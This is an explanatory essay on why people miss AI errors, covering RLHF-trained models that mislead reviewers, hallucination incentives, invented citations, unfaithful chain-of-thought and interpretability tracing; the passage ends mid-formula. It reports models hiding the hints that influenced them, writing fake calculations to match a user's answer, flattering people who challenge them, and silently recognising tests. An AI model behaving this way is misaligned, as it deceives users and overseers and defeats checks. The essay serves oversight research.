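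Distrusting AI in general does not necessarily protect people from a particular false claim. In two experiments with 1,223 people, *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* tested responses to a misleading AI-written article. An advance warning lowered people's trust in AI text but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. A disclaimer had no effect either. Correcting the article's claims reduced its influence, and combining a correction with a warning eliminated it, but someone has to find an error before it can be corrected.

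Rewarding accuracy and giving immediate feedback have a clearer effect when combined. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the control group, but still followed more than half. They got 64.2% of questions right without the chatbot, but only 45.5% when a wrong chatbot answer was available. Shaw and Nave introduced the payments and the feedback together, so the experiment cannot show which of them helped. Immediate feedback is also rare outside a laboratory.

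Marcoccia and colleagues tested financial incentives without giving participants feedback. Participants gained $0.10 for a correct answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the experiment that also measured confidence, people with access to AI asked for its advice slightly less often when money was at stake, and the share of questions they answered correctly rose from 10% to 17%. That was still well below the 33% that people with the same incentive but no AI answered correctly.

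Extra time does not guarantee more checking. Shaw and Nave gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle and others as long as they liked. Participants followed 72.3% of the wrong AI answers they consulted when under time pressure, and 74.6% when not. But regular AI users interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said that, when short of time, they cared more about finishing a task than about understanding how the AI had produced its output.

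Designers can also add friction, a step that slows users down and prompts them to think. Participants in Virk and Liu's study had to restate the AI's method in their own words before judging it, but they still missed serious flaws. In a second survey with 18 people, Virk and Liu broke the explanations into clearly separated steps. Eight of nine people then noticed that the AI had tested only one price, compared with five of ten before. When each step also came with two alternative methods, only four of nine noticed. The alternatives were often too technical for participants, although those who saw them found more flaws on some other tasks.

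Making people request an AI's advice seems to achieve very little. In two experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, participants with no money at stake declined to answer 2% of questions when they had to request the AI's answer and 1% when it was displayed automatically.

Making an answer easier to check is a more promising approach. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, users defer to an AI more often when its output is harder to verify. Explanations do not consistently solve this, and they sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. The bookkeeper would probably find a list of the bills in the total more useful than a paragraph on how the assistant added them up.

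Finding one error can make people check more carefully for others. An interviewee told Dissanayake and colleagues that finding a citation to a non-existent article "snapped me out of it". The researchers could not tell from the interviews whether people stay careful for long after such a failure.

### When errors become rare

If noticing errors keeps people alert, a more accurate system may make them worse at catching the errors that remain. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research on human monitoring as showing that people detect a signal less well as it becomes rarer and as they watch for longer. Another of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

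An invented example shows what this could mean in practice. A bookkeeper's assistant produces 1,000 totals a year, of which 5% are wrong, and the bookkeeper catches 20% of the errors. The firm then buys a better assistant that is wrong only 1% of the time. Because errors are now so rare, the bookkeeper checks less carefully and catches only 5% of them. The number of missed errors is

N × e × (1 − d),

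where N is the number of answers, e the share that are wrong and d the share of errors that the user catches.

| | Old assistant | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong totals per year | 50 | 10 |
| Errors caught | 10 | 0.5 |
| Errors missed | 40 | 9.5 |
| Share of errors missed | 80% | 95% |
| Error rate as it appears to the bookkeeper | 1% | 0.05% |

The firm is better off with the new assistant. Even if the bookkeeper stopped checking, only 10 errors a year would get through, compared with 40 before. But the bookkeeper now misses a larger share of the errors and has a less accurate impression of the assistant. The bookkeeper will catch an error only about once every two years, and the assistant is wrong 20 times as often as it seems to be, compared with five times for the old one.

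The drop from 20% to 5% is an assumption, and none of the experiments above measured it. Most of them included far more errors than a good assistant makes. About half of the chatbot's answers were wrong in Shaw and Nave's experiments, and nearly all were wrong in the film experiments. Such frequent errors give people more chances to become suspicious, so people could miss a larger share in everyday work. They could also miss a smaller share, because people at work often know their material and have more to lose.

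People do respond to errors they know about. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then said how much they would pay to use the tool on a new diagram, with a $0.50 reward if it succeeded. They offered an average of $0.27 after seeing one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Whether the tool had failed on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference.

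Participants saw a summary of the results before they made their offers, so the experiment did not measure missed errors. Even with that summary, a fivefold increase in errors lowered their offers by less than a quarter. If the tool had kept the same success rate on the new diagrams, a chance to use it would have been worth $0.45 at the lowest error rate and $0.25 at the highest, though participants had reason to expect a different success rate because they had to write their own instructions for the tool.

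The bookkeeper has no such summary and can adjust only to the errors that are discovered. With the new assistant, almost none are discovered, so the firm may give it more work. If it produces 4,000 totals a year at the same rates, 38 errors will go undetected, nearly as many as with the old one.

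## Why do some wrong answers give the user nothing to notice?

Users notice many errors because an argument contradicts itself or a program crashes. When a wrong answer shows no such sign, they can detect it only by checking it against something outside the answer, like the bookkeeper's four bills. Some common training methods can remove the signs of an error without removing the error. Others encourage a model to state guesses in the same tone as facts.

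### Training on approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used form of post-training, developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the original model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) explain in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that the score is a proxy for the approval of a person with limited time, which is itself a proxy for correctness. Answers that only look right can therefore score highly.

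Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers and raters would notice 60 of them. Training might lead it to answer 50 of those 60 correctly. Readers would then miss 40 of the remaining 50 errors, or 80%, up from 40%. They are no worse off, because they missed the same 40 errors before. But if training instead makes those 50 answers look right without correcting them, all 100 errors remain and readers miss 90.

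Wen and colleagues tested whether the harmful version happens in practice. In a reading task, a small model received a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (fragments of words), chose between two answers and argued for its choice. They trained it with two rewards. One imitated people's judgements of such arguments, and the other came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. In a programming task, another small model earned a reward when its program passed the two easiest tests for a problem. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because reviewers in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

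For the reading task, 35 reviewers had 3 minutes per question to read the passage and the model's argument and decide which answer was correct. Ten students had 10 minutes to judge each program, which they could run. Reviewers earned more money for correct verdicts. The false positives below are wrong answers that reviewers judged correct, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

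| Task and reward | False positives before RLHF | False positives after RLHF | Rise in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming, reward from two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

RLHF made the models' answers hardly any more correct. Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its errors easier to notice. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The faulty programs became harder to read but could still pass all the tests that reviewers wrote. In one example, a program that passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests passed the reviewer's tests, while the earlier model's program, which passed 58.3% of the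 full set, failed early. Reviewers spent slightly longer on each program than before, so they had not become careless.

### A failed replication

A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on how far these figures apply to ordinary training. They examined the code and found that the reward model for the reading task never received the passage, so it could favour an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The software also cut each passage to a small fragment before giving it to the model in training. GPT-4o, used to compare the full and shortened texts, classified about 86–88% of the fragments as lacking enough information to answer the question. A model trained this way can learn to argue well but not to answer correctly. When they re-ran the original training, the model ended up choosing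 the same letter about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, but supplied the missing text, used a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the cuts alone may not explain the original result. They re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions had also lost text, and that a length limit might have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

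Wen and colleagues defended their design in a reply published with another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They said many companies cut texts to save computing power, and that withholding the passage imitated reviewers who have no time to check long sources. This fairly describes some rating work, but the original paper presented the set-up as standard practice and mentioned neither restriction.

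The reviewers did approve more of these models' errors, but the experiment now shows only what can happen when the person or system giving the reward cannot see the evidence, not that ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general risk, and they say that training on users' approval has misled people in commercial products. Replacing human raters with AI does not automatically remove this risk. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes AI graders as favouring longer answers and often passing fluent answers with subtle factual errors.

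### Measuring whether a justification helps

A false positive rate covers only wrong answers, so a reader could reduce it to zero by rejecting every answer. A fair measure must also include right answers. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a measure for error verifiability, which is how well the justification given with an answer helps a reader tell whether the answer is right.

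A rater first judges an answer without its justification. This sorts the answers into four groups: wrong answers that the rater accepts (false positives, FP), wrong answers that the rater rejects (true negatives, TN), right answers that the rater rejects (false negatives, FN) and right answers that the rater accepts (true positives, TP). A rater then judges the answers with their justifications. For each group, v is the share of these later verdicts that are correct, and the balanced score is the plain average:

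v_bal = ¼ (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP).

Suppose a model gets 90 out of 100 questions right. One reader accepts every answer without reading the justification, while another uses the justifications to look for errors.

| Group | Answers | Correct verdicts, accepting reader | Correct verdicts, checking reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, accepted at first (FP) | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Wrong, rejected at first (TN) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
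| Right, rejected at first (FN) | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Right, accepted at first (TP) | 80 | 80 | 76 |
| Accuracy | | 90% | 91% |
| Balanced score | | 0.50 | 0.81 |

The reader who accepts every answer is right 90% of the time but catches no errors. Their balanced score is ¼ (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) = 0.5, no better than tossing a coin. The reader who checks answers is only one percentage point more accurate but has a far higher balanced score.

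Zhu and colleagues had 19 university students judge answers to competition-style maths problems, using a set of 40 answers. Each student judged eight answers without justifications and eight with them, with no scratch paper and at most four minutes per answer. They were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them. The difference is about four verdicts out of roughly 150, so it is not good evidence that justifications do harm, but they did not visibly help either. These students could often solve the problems themselves, and people who can't may depend on the justification much more.

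Three small AI models served as raters for the larger comparisons. Their agreement with the students was about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is high enough to be useful, but the results below are mainly about what convinces other models.

### Better models, less noticeable errors

Zhu and colleagues conclude that post-training and larger models raise accuracy while verifiability stays flat or falls, but their detailed figures for post-training are more mixed. They evaluated two small open models on four tests at different stages of training. In all eight cases, both measures rose from the first version to the last, accuracy by 13 to 56 percentage points and the balanced score by 0.05 to 0.13. After preference training, the balanced score fell only on a test of school arithmetic.

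The gains came mostly from right answers, which raters became better at recognising. The average score across the two groups of wrong answers fell in three of the eight cases and rose by less than 0.03 in the others. So post-training produced many more correct answers, but the justifications for the remaining wrong answers were about as misleading as before, and in a few cases more so.

The drop is clearer between weaker and stronger models. These are some of the results for the school arithmetic test:

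| Model | Accuracy | Balanced score | Share caught of wrong answers first accepted | Share caught of wrong answers first rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9% | 0.80 | 59.5% | 76.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 75.4% | 0.76 | 46.9% | 72.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97.2% | 0.64 | 22.3% | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9% | 0.57 | 7.3% | 26.3% |

The last column is the most worrying. Raters had rejected these wrong answers from DeepSeek-V3 when they saw only the answer, but accepted nearly three-quarters of them once they saw the justification.

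Several things could exaggerate the pattern. The raters could reason in writing before judging an answer without a justification, but had to judge justified answers immediately, so they may have lost some accuracy by thinking less. DeepSeek-V3 also made few mistakes on this test, which makes its percentages uncertain. The questions that a strong model still gets wrong are probably harder to judge. The pattern also has exceptions. On the competition maths test, for example, Llama 4 Maverick was right 90% of the time and had the highest balanced score of the seven models.

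Readers may still miss fewer errors in total with DeepSeek-V3, because it got only about 4% of the arithmetic questions wrong, compared with 25% for OLMo 2. But they lose the ability to tell which answers need checking.

### What made errors easier to see

Changing the style of a justification did little. Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite justifications as numbered steps, in more formal language or in a shorter form. All three versions lowered the score on school arithmetic and had small, inconsistent effects elsewhere. The researchers also tried adding expressions of doubt where the model's own confidence was low. This helped little, and usually no more than adding doubt to every answer, because the model's confidence did not reliably identify its errors.

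Arguing with the model may not help either. The Axios article *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Harvard study in which consultants challenged answers they believed were wrong. The more they objected, the more the model used flattery and other persuasion tactics.

Two methods raised the score, both using information from outside the original justification. In "reflect-and-rephrase", a model compares the answer with other answers to the same question, then rewrites the justification to show where they disagree. This raised the balanced score by 0.02 to 0.08 on both maths tests for all three models that Zhu and colleagues tried. Results on factual questions were mixed, probably because several answers can repeat the same false claim.

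Comparing answers works best for catching errors that a model makes only some of the time, which can be common even in good models. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports on a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4%.

For factual questions, Zhu and colleagues used "oracle-rephrase". One model splits the justification into separate claims, a stronger model labels each as correct, incorrect or impossible to verify, and the first model adds visible notes about the doubtful ones. This raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09 on two tests. The method needs a checker with more factual knowledge than the model it checks, and anyone who has one might do better to ask it the question directly. The reader also has to trust the notes, which can be wrong.

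### Why models guess

Even a grader who knows every correct answer can encourage convincing errors by using the wrong scoring rule. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Even guessing a day of the year at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular tests worked this way, while the tenth could give partial credit for expressing uncertainty. A developer who trains a model to do well on such tests therefore has a reason to make it guess.

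They propose announcing a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess then earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. If t is 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points, and only an answer with more than a 90% chance of being right is worth giving. (The paper lists the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3. The slip is easy to miss and easy to confirm, because the formula is on the same page.)

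The guesses look plausible because of pre-training. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which fits its training text well will produce errors even if the text contains none. Their proof links writing valid statements to the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and invalid. For questions with a limited set of possible responses, the result is roughly

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − V/E − δ,

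where V is the largest number of valid responses to any question, E is the smallest number of wrong ones, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the training text, which is normally a small number. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If the model can sort birthday statements no better than a coin toss, its sorting error rate is 0.5 and it will be wrong at least 1 − 2/364 of the time, or about 99%, when δ is close to zero.

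Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it is missing. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model fresh from pre-training to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A reader who doesn't know the date has no pattern to check the answer against either, and "30 September" reads just as fluently when it is wrong.

Confident errors are still avoidable in a finished product, because developers can train a model to decline to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper, makes this point in response to the common claim that such errors are inevitable. Models differ widely in how often they decline. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) quotes results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis for questions that models could not answer correctly. GLM-5.2 gave a wrong answer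 instead of declining 28% of the time, Claude Fable 5 48%, and GPT-5.5 86%. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that by November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 4.2% on an updated version of the test. The two versions may not be fully comparable, but differences this large suggest that how often a model guesses depends heavily on how developers train it.

### Invented references

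A reader who sees a case name or a journal article tends to assume that somebody has looked it up, but references become a less reliable sign of quality when models invent them. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked open models 900 questions at different stages of training. Post-training raised the overall rate of invented references from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking post-trained models for references raised the rate sharply, and by more than asking for a longer answer did.

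Naboulsi also built an automatic grader that judged only the surface features of references, not whether the works existed. It rated the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more references. Such a grader would reward invented references, but the study does not show that any developer's grader did. Naboulsi had also predicted that post-training would raise invention most where the incentive to invent was strongest, but it did not. The models may simply have been following the instruction to supply references, and Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven".

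The newest commercial models may have largely stopped inventing references. *AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more*, an article by Gubailovsky in the Russian magazine TechInsider, reports a Stanford study in which they almost never did so. The same study found that models had become more inclined to agree with the user, which is harder for the user to recognise as an error.

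### Can a program detect what a reader cannot?

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that automatic error detection is impossible in many cases if the detector learns only from correct statements. In their setup, the detector is given a list of possible "worlds", each a set of true statements, but isn't told which world is real. It receives true statements from the real world one at a time and can check whether the language model would produce any given statement. After each step, it outputs a verdict on whether the language model ever produces a false statement. It succeeds if, from some point on, its verdict is always right.

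An invented example shows how this can fail. A firm's valid invoice numbers either run from 1 to some last number or go on for ever, and a model treats every whole number as valid. The detector is given only valid numbers, so after receiving 1 to 500 it can't tell whether 501 is invalid or just hasn't come up yet. Suppose somebody keeps giving it numbers up to 500 until it reports that the model is wrong, which it must eventually do in case 500 is the last number. They then give it 501 and repeat the process with each new number. If the numbers go on for ever, the model is right, but the detector will wrongly report an error again and again.

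Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible exactly when the detector could eventually work out which world is real, which earlier theorists had shown to be impossible for most collections of worlds. Their example of a collection where no detector can work is a poor one. Its worlds are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, so the smallest number in each world identifies it, and the detector is bound to see that number eventually.

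The theorem assumes that every statement is clearly true or false, the examples contain no mistakes, and users ask no questions. It also assumes that the detector has unlimited time and computing power and judges everything the model could ever produce, not one answer. Karbasi and colleagues argue that most of these simplifications make the task easier, so failure under them is a bad sign for real detectors. But the theorem does not rule out an imperfect detector that would still be very useful, such as one that caught 95% of wrong invoice totals.

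Karbasi and colleagues prove that the detector can always succeed eventually if it also receives false statements labelled as false. In the invoice example, one label marking 501 as invalid would be enough. But the proof assumes that somebody eventually labels every possible statement correctly, and there may be nobody who can do this for a birthday that was never recorded or a diagnosis that experts dispute.

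Experiments also suggest that outside evidence makes wrong answers easier to detect. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) compares detectors on questions about scientists. Each detector's score is the probability that it ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. Detectors that used only the model's uncertainty or internal activity scored between 0.52 and 0.73. One that could compare the answer with complete profiles of the scientists scored up to 0.99.

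AI checkers likewise do well when the contrary evidence is in front of them. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The models were always given a review that revealed the problem. They caught at least 99% of the errors, even when the recommendation came with a false claim that somebody had verified the requirement. Longer accounts of the verification made some models reject more of the correct recommendations. The worst-affected model rejected 58% of them with no account and 96% with the most elaborate one. The experiment did not include errors where the contrary evidence was missing, which are the ones that give a reader nothing to notice.

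### How far checkable output helps

Computer-checked proofs come closest to avoiding this problem. The author, human or AI, writes the proof in a formal language, and a program checks that every step follows from the rules, so a persuasive style can't affect the result. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. For example, a valid proof can show that a payment program never pays the same invoice number twice, but a supplier who sends the same bill under a new number will still get paid twice. Reading the statement is usually far less work than reading the proof, and it is the part that most needs a reader's attention.

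Ordinary software tests offer weaker protection because they cover only some cases. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the faulty programs passed the reviewers' tests but failed others. If developers also reward a model for passing a small set of tests, those tests become a poor guide to whether its programs work.

A linked source gives the reader something to check, but checking takes effort, because the reader has to confirm that the source exists, that it supports the claim and that nothing later in it contradicts the claim. Naboulsi cites research that found errors of this kind in 17–33% of answers from commercial legal tools, even though those tools search a database of cases before answering. People also do not always check. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had recorded 1,598 US court cases involving references invented by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier. Those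 errors went undetected even though a lawyer can find out in minutes whether a case exists.

Links also don't reveal omissions. If the bookkeeping assistant linked to each of the three bills in its total, the bookkeeper would still have to remember the courier to notice the error. A list of the files the assistant had left out, and why, would show the missing €310.

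## Can the source of an error be found inside the model?

The bookkeeper could learn from a list of left-out files that the assistant had dropped the courier's bill, but not why. If the request was clear and the surrounding software gave the model all four bills intact, the cause lies in something the model learned. An investigator can look for it in the model's written reasoning, the activity in its network as it produced the answer, or the text it trained on. Researchers have traced particular errors in each of these ways, though seldom to their origin. The methods that get closest to a cause also need access that most users do not have.

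### What the model writes about its own reasoning

If the assistant had written "The courier's paper is a statement, so I have left it out", the bookkeeper would have had an explanation, but it might not have been the true one. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) calls stated reasoning "faithful" when its steps correspond to the process that produced the answer. That process is hard to observe, so researchers usually look for inconsistent behaviour instead.

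In the most common test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint in the prompt that points to one option, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the switch, because nothing else in the prompt changed. The researchers then check whether the model's stated reasoning mentions the hint.

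Anthropic researchers ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation is no more reliable than a short one. When further training led a model to exploit hints more often, it mentioned them in less than 2% of cases.

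Young repeated the test on 12 openly available models with 498 questions. Among answers influenced by a hint, the share whose reasoning acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method predicted this rate better than model size did. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints about their own previous answers, doing so 35.5% of the time.

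Such figures depend partly on the judging method. Three automatic methods applied to the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and for hints based on a professor's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but a gap of 50 points is hard to explain by the choice of method.

The problem also occurs without artificially planted hints. Suppose someone asks a model whether the courier's bill is larger than the printer's and, in a separate chat, whether the printer's is larger than the courier's. If it answers "yes" both times and argues well for each answer, something other than the arguments probably determined its answers, perhaps a leaning towards "yes". *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* looked for such contradictions in standard tests, with no hints or special instructions.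 Models trained to reason at length before answering were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

A model can also misdescribe how it reached a correct answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway in the network estimated that the sum was near 92. Another worked out only the last digit, using a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

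Lindsey and colleagues attribute this to the model having learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while its way of adding numbers developed as training adjusted its weights. So if the rough estimate were too high and the model answered 105, it might still describe the schoolbook method, and the bookkeeper would look for a carrying mistake that never happened.

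Another test changes the model's written reasoning instead of adding to the prompt. Researchers cut the steps short or insert a mistake, then see whether the final answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the steps did not determine it. Young cites work by Lanham and colleagues, who tried this on Claude models and found that the effect varied substantially from task to task.

Stated reasoning is therefore most useful as a source of hypotheses. An explanation that mentions the "Statement" heading gives the bookkeeper something to test, though the heading may have mattered even if the explanation omits it. The bookkeeper can change the heading to "Invoice" and ask again several times, since answers vary between runs. If the total then becomes €3,000 every time, the heading mattered, regardless of the model's explanation.

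A model's written reasoning may offer fewer clues to the source of an error in future. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Following the activity inside the network

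Anyone who has a model's weights can record the value of every unit while the model answers a question. Interpreting those values is much harder, because a single unit is usually involved in many unrelated tasks. Attribution graphs, which Lindsey and colleagues used on the addition problem, are one way to get around this difficulty.

The researchers first train a substitute for a large part of the network. Its 30 million "features" together approximate what the original units do. Training keeps almost all features inactive at any moment, so an active one often corresponds to something recognisable, such as Texas or the start of an apology. The researchers name a feature by reading the passages in which it is active.

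The researchers then take a single prompt and calculate how much each active feature raised or lowered later features and, eventually, the answer. They draw these effects as a graph of points and arrows. The substitute never matches the model exactly, so the graph also contains "error nodes" for the activity that the features do not explain. They delete the points and arrows that contributed little and group features with related meanings.

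The graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about the real one. To test it, researchers turn a group of features up or down in the real model and see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts. For example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph contains a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

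The researchers used the same method to find out why the model sometimes invents facts. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku replied that it could find no record of him. The graph contained a group of "can't answer" features that appear to be active by default in any conversation with a user, and a second group, for unfamiliar names, that strengthened them. When the question was about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers became active and suppressed both groups, and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the "known" features for Batkin, the model named a sport, apparently at random.

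Names that the model half recognises can set off the same mechanism. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and were holding back the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the "known" features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Without any intervention, it had also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study.

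In the Karpathy case, the model seems to have answered because it recognised the name, when it should have answered only if it knew the answer. Kalai and colleagues' work on test scoring explains why training can favour guessing, and this finding identifies a signal that allowed one particular guess. A developer could use the finding, for instance by training the model on more questions about little-known facts about famous people. But the graph does not show which training examples produced the mechanism, or whether any of them was at fault.

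The evidence for the mechanism is good but incomplete. The researchers expected that activating the "unknown name" features would make the model decline to answer about Jordan, but it did not. They also had to change features by large amounts relative to their normal activity to get interesting effects. They conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its method for tracing a model's computation gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and the published examples come from those successes. Even these examples capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The method also takes as given how the network moves information from one part of the text to another, so it cannot explain why the model attended to a particular word.

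Omissions are especially hard to trace because the graph is built from active features, and an omission may come from a feature that stayed inactive. Lindsey and colleagues met this problem with a trick question that got the model to start giving instructions for a bomb. The graph did not show why the model's features for refusing had failed to activate, so they had to compare it with a case in which the model did refuse. An investigator of the missing €310 would probably need to make a similar comparison between the courier's bill headed "Statement" and the same bill headed "Invoice".

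A model's internal activity can also show that its stated reasoning is false. In one experiment, a user asked a model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, which it can't work out directly, and claimed to have got 4 by hand. The model wrote out what looked like a calculation and gave the cosine as 0.8. According to the graph of its internal activity, it had divided the user's 4 by 5 to get 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the calculation changed to fit. In a similar problem that needed only the square root of 0.64, the model got the correct result whatever the user suggested.

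### From wiring diagrams to readable summaries

Newer tools translate a model's internal activity into words without mapping most of its internal connections. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model under study. One turns a list of activity values into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the values from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt values match the originals, so the description has to contain information about the original values.

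This training does not directly reward a description for being true, so a fluent description of a model's activity could mislead an investigator just as a fluent answer misleads a user. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions became more informative as training went on, and they checked their case studies with other methods. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model's activity indicated it was being tested, though the model had not written this anywhere.

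*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which picks out concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes these concepts as a small set of internal patterns, each linked to a word, that the model can report on and use in silent reasoning. If the lens picked out "duplicate" while the assistant was processing the courier's bill, an investigator would have a lead. But a concept can be present without affecting the answer, so the investigator would still have to suppress the pattern and see whether the bill returned to the total. Other researchers use internal activity to look for the step where an agent went wrong.

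Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed these tools, no longer puts most of its effort into explaining networks completely. Lindsey writes that this has proved difficult, and that the team now favours safety work that can produce results within about 18 months. That work includes finding the root causes of incidents in which Claude models behaved badly, which often requires knowing what influenced a decision. Anthropic already monitors its products using tools that translate a model's activity into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team had also moved away from ambitious reverse engineering a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

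*Reify This* (Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht, 2026) objects to the aim of interpretability research itself, arguing that it mistakes abstractions and statistical artefacts for real things inside the network. This criticism applies well to labels such as "known answer", which people choose after reading examples. It has less force against experiments that change features and observe the result, and for tracing an error, a reliable effect matters more than a perfect label. For example, activating one group of features made the model invent a sport for Batkin, and that effect is real even if "known answer" is a poor name for the group.

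### Searching the training data

A model's internal activity can show how it came to leave out a bill, but an investigator has to examine the training data to find out where it learned to do so. The most direct method would be to delete a suspect text, retrain the model and see whether the error disappears. Retraining a large model could take months each time, so researchers try to predict the result instead.

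Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to modern machine learning in 2017, make this prediction from the finished model. Let f be a number that describes the output, such as the probability of the wrong answer. If the model trained on n examples, removing the example z changes f by approximately

(1/n) × ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

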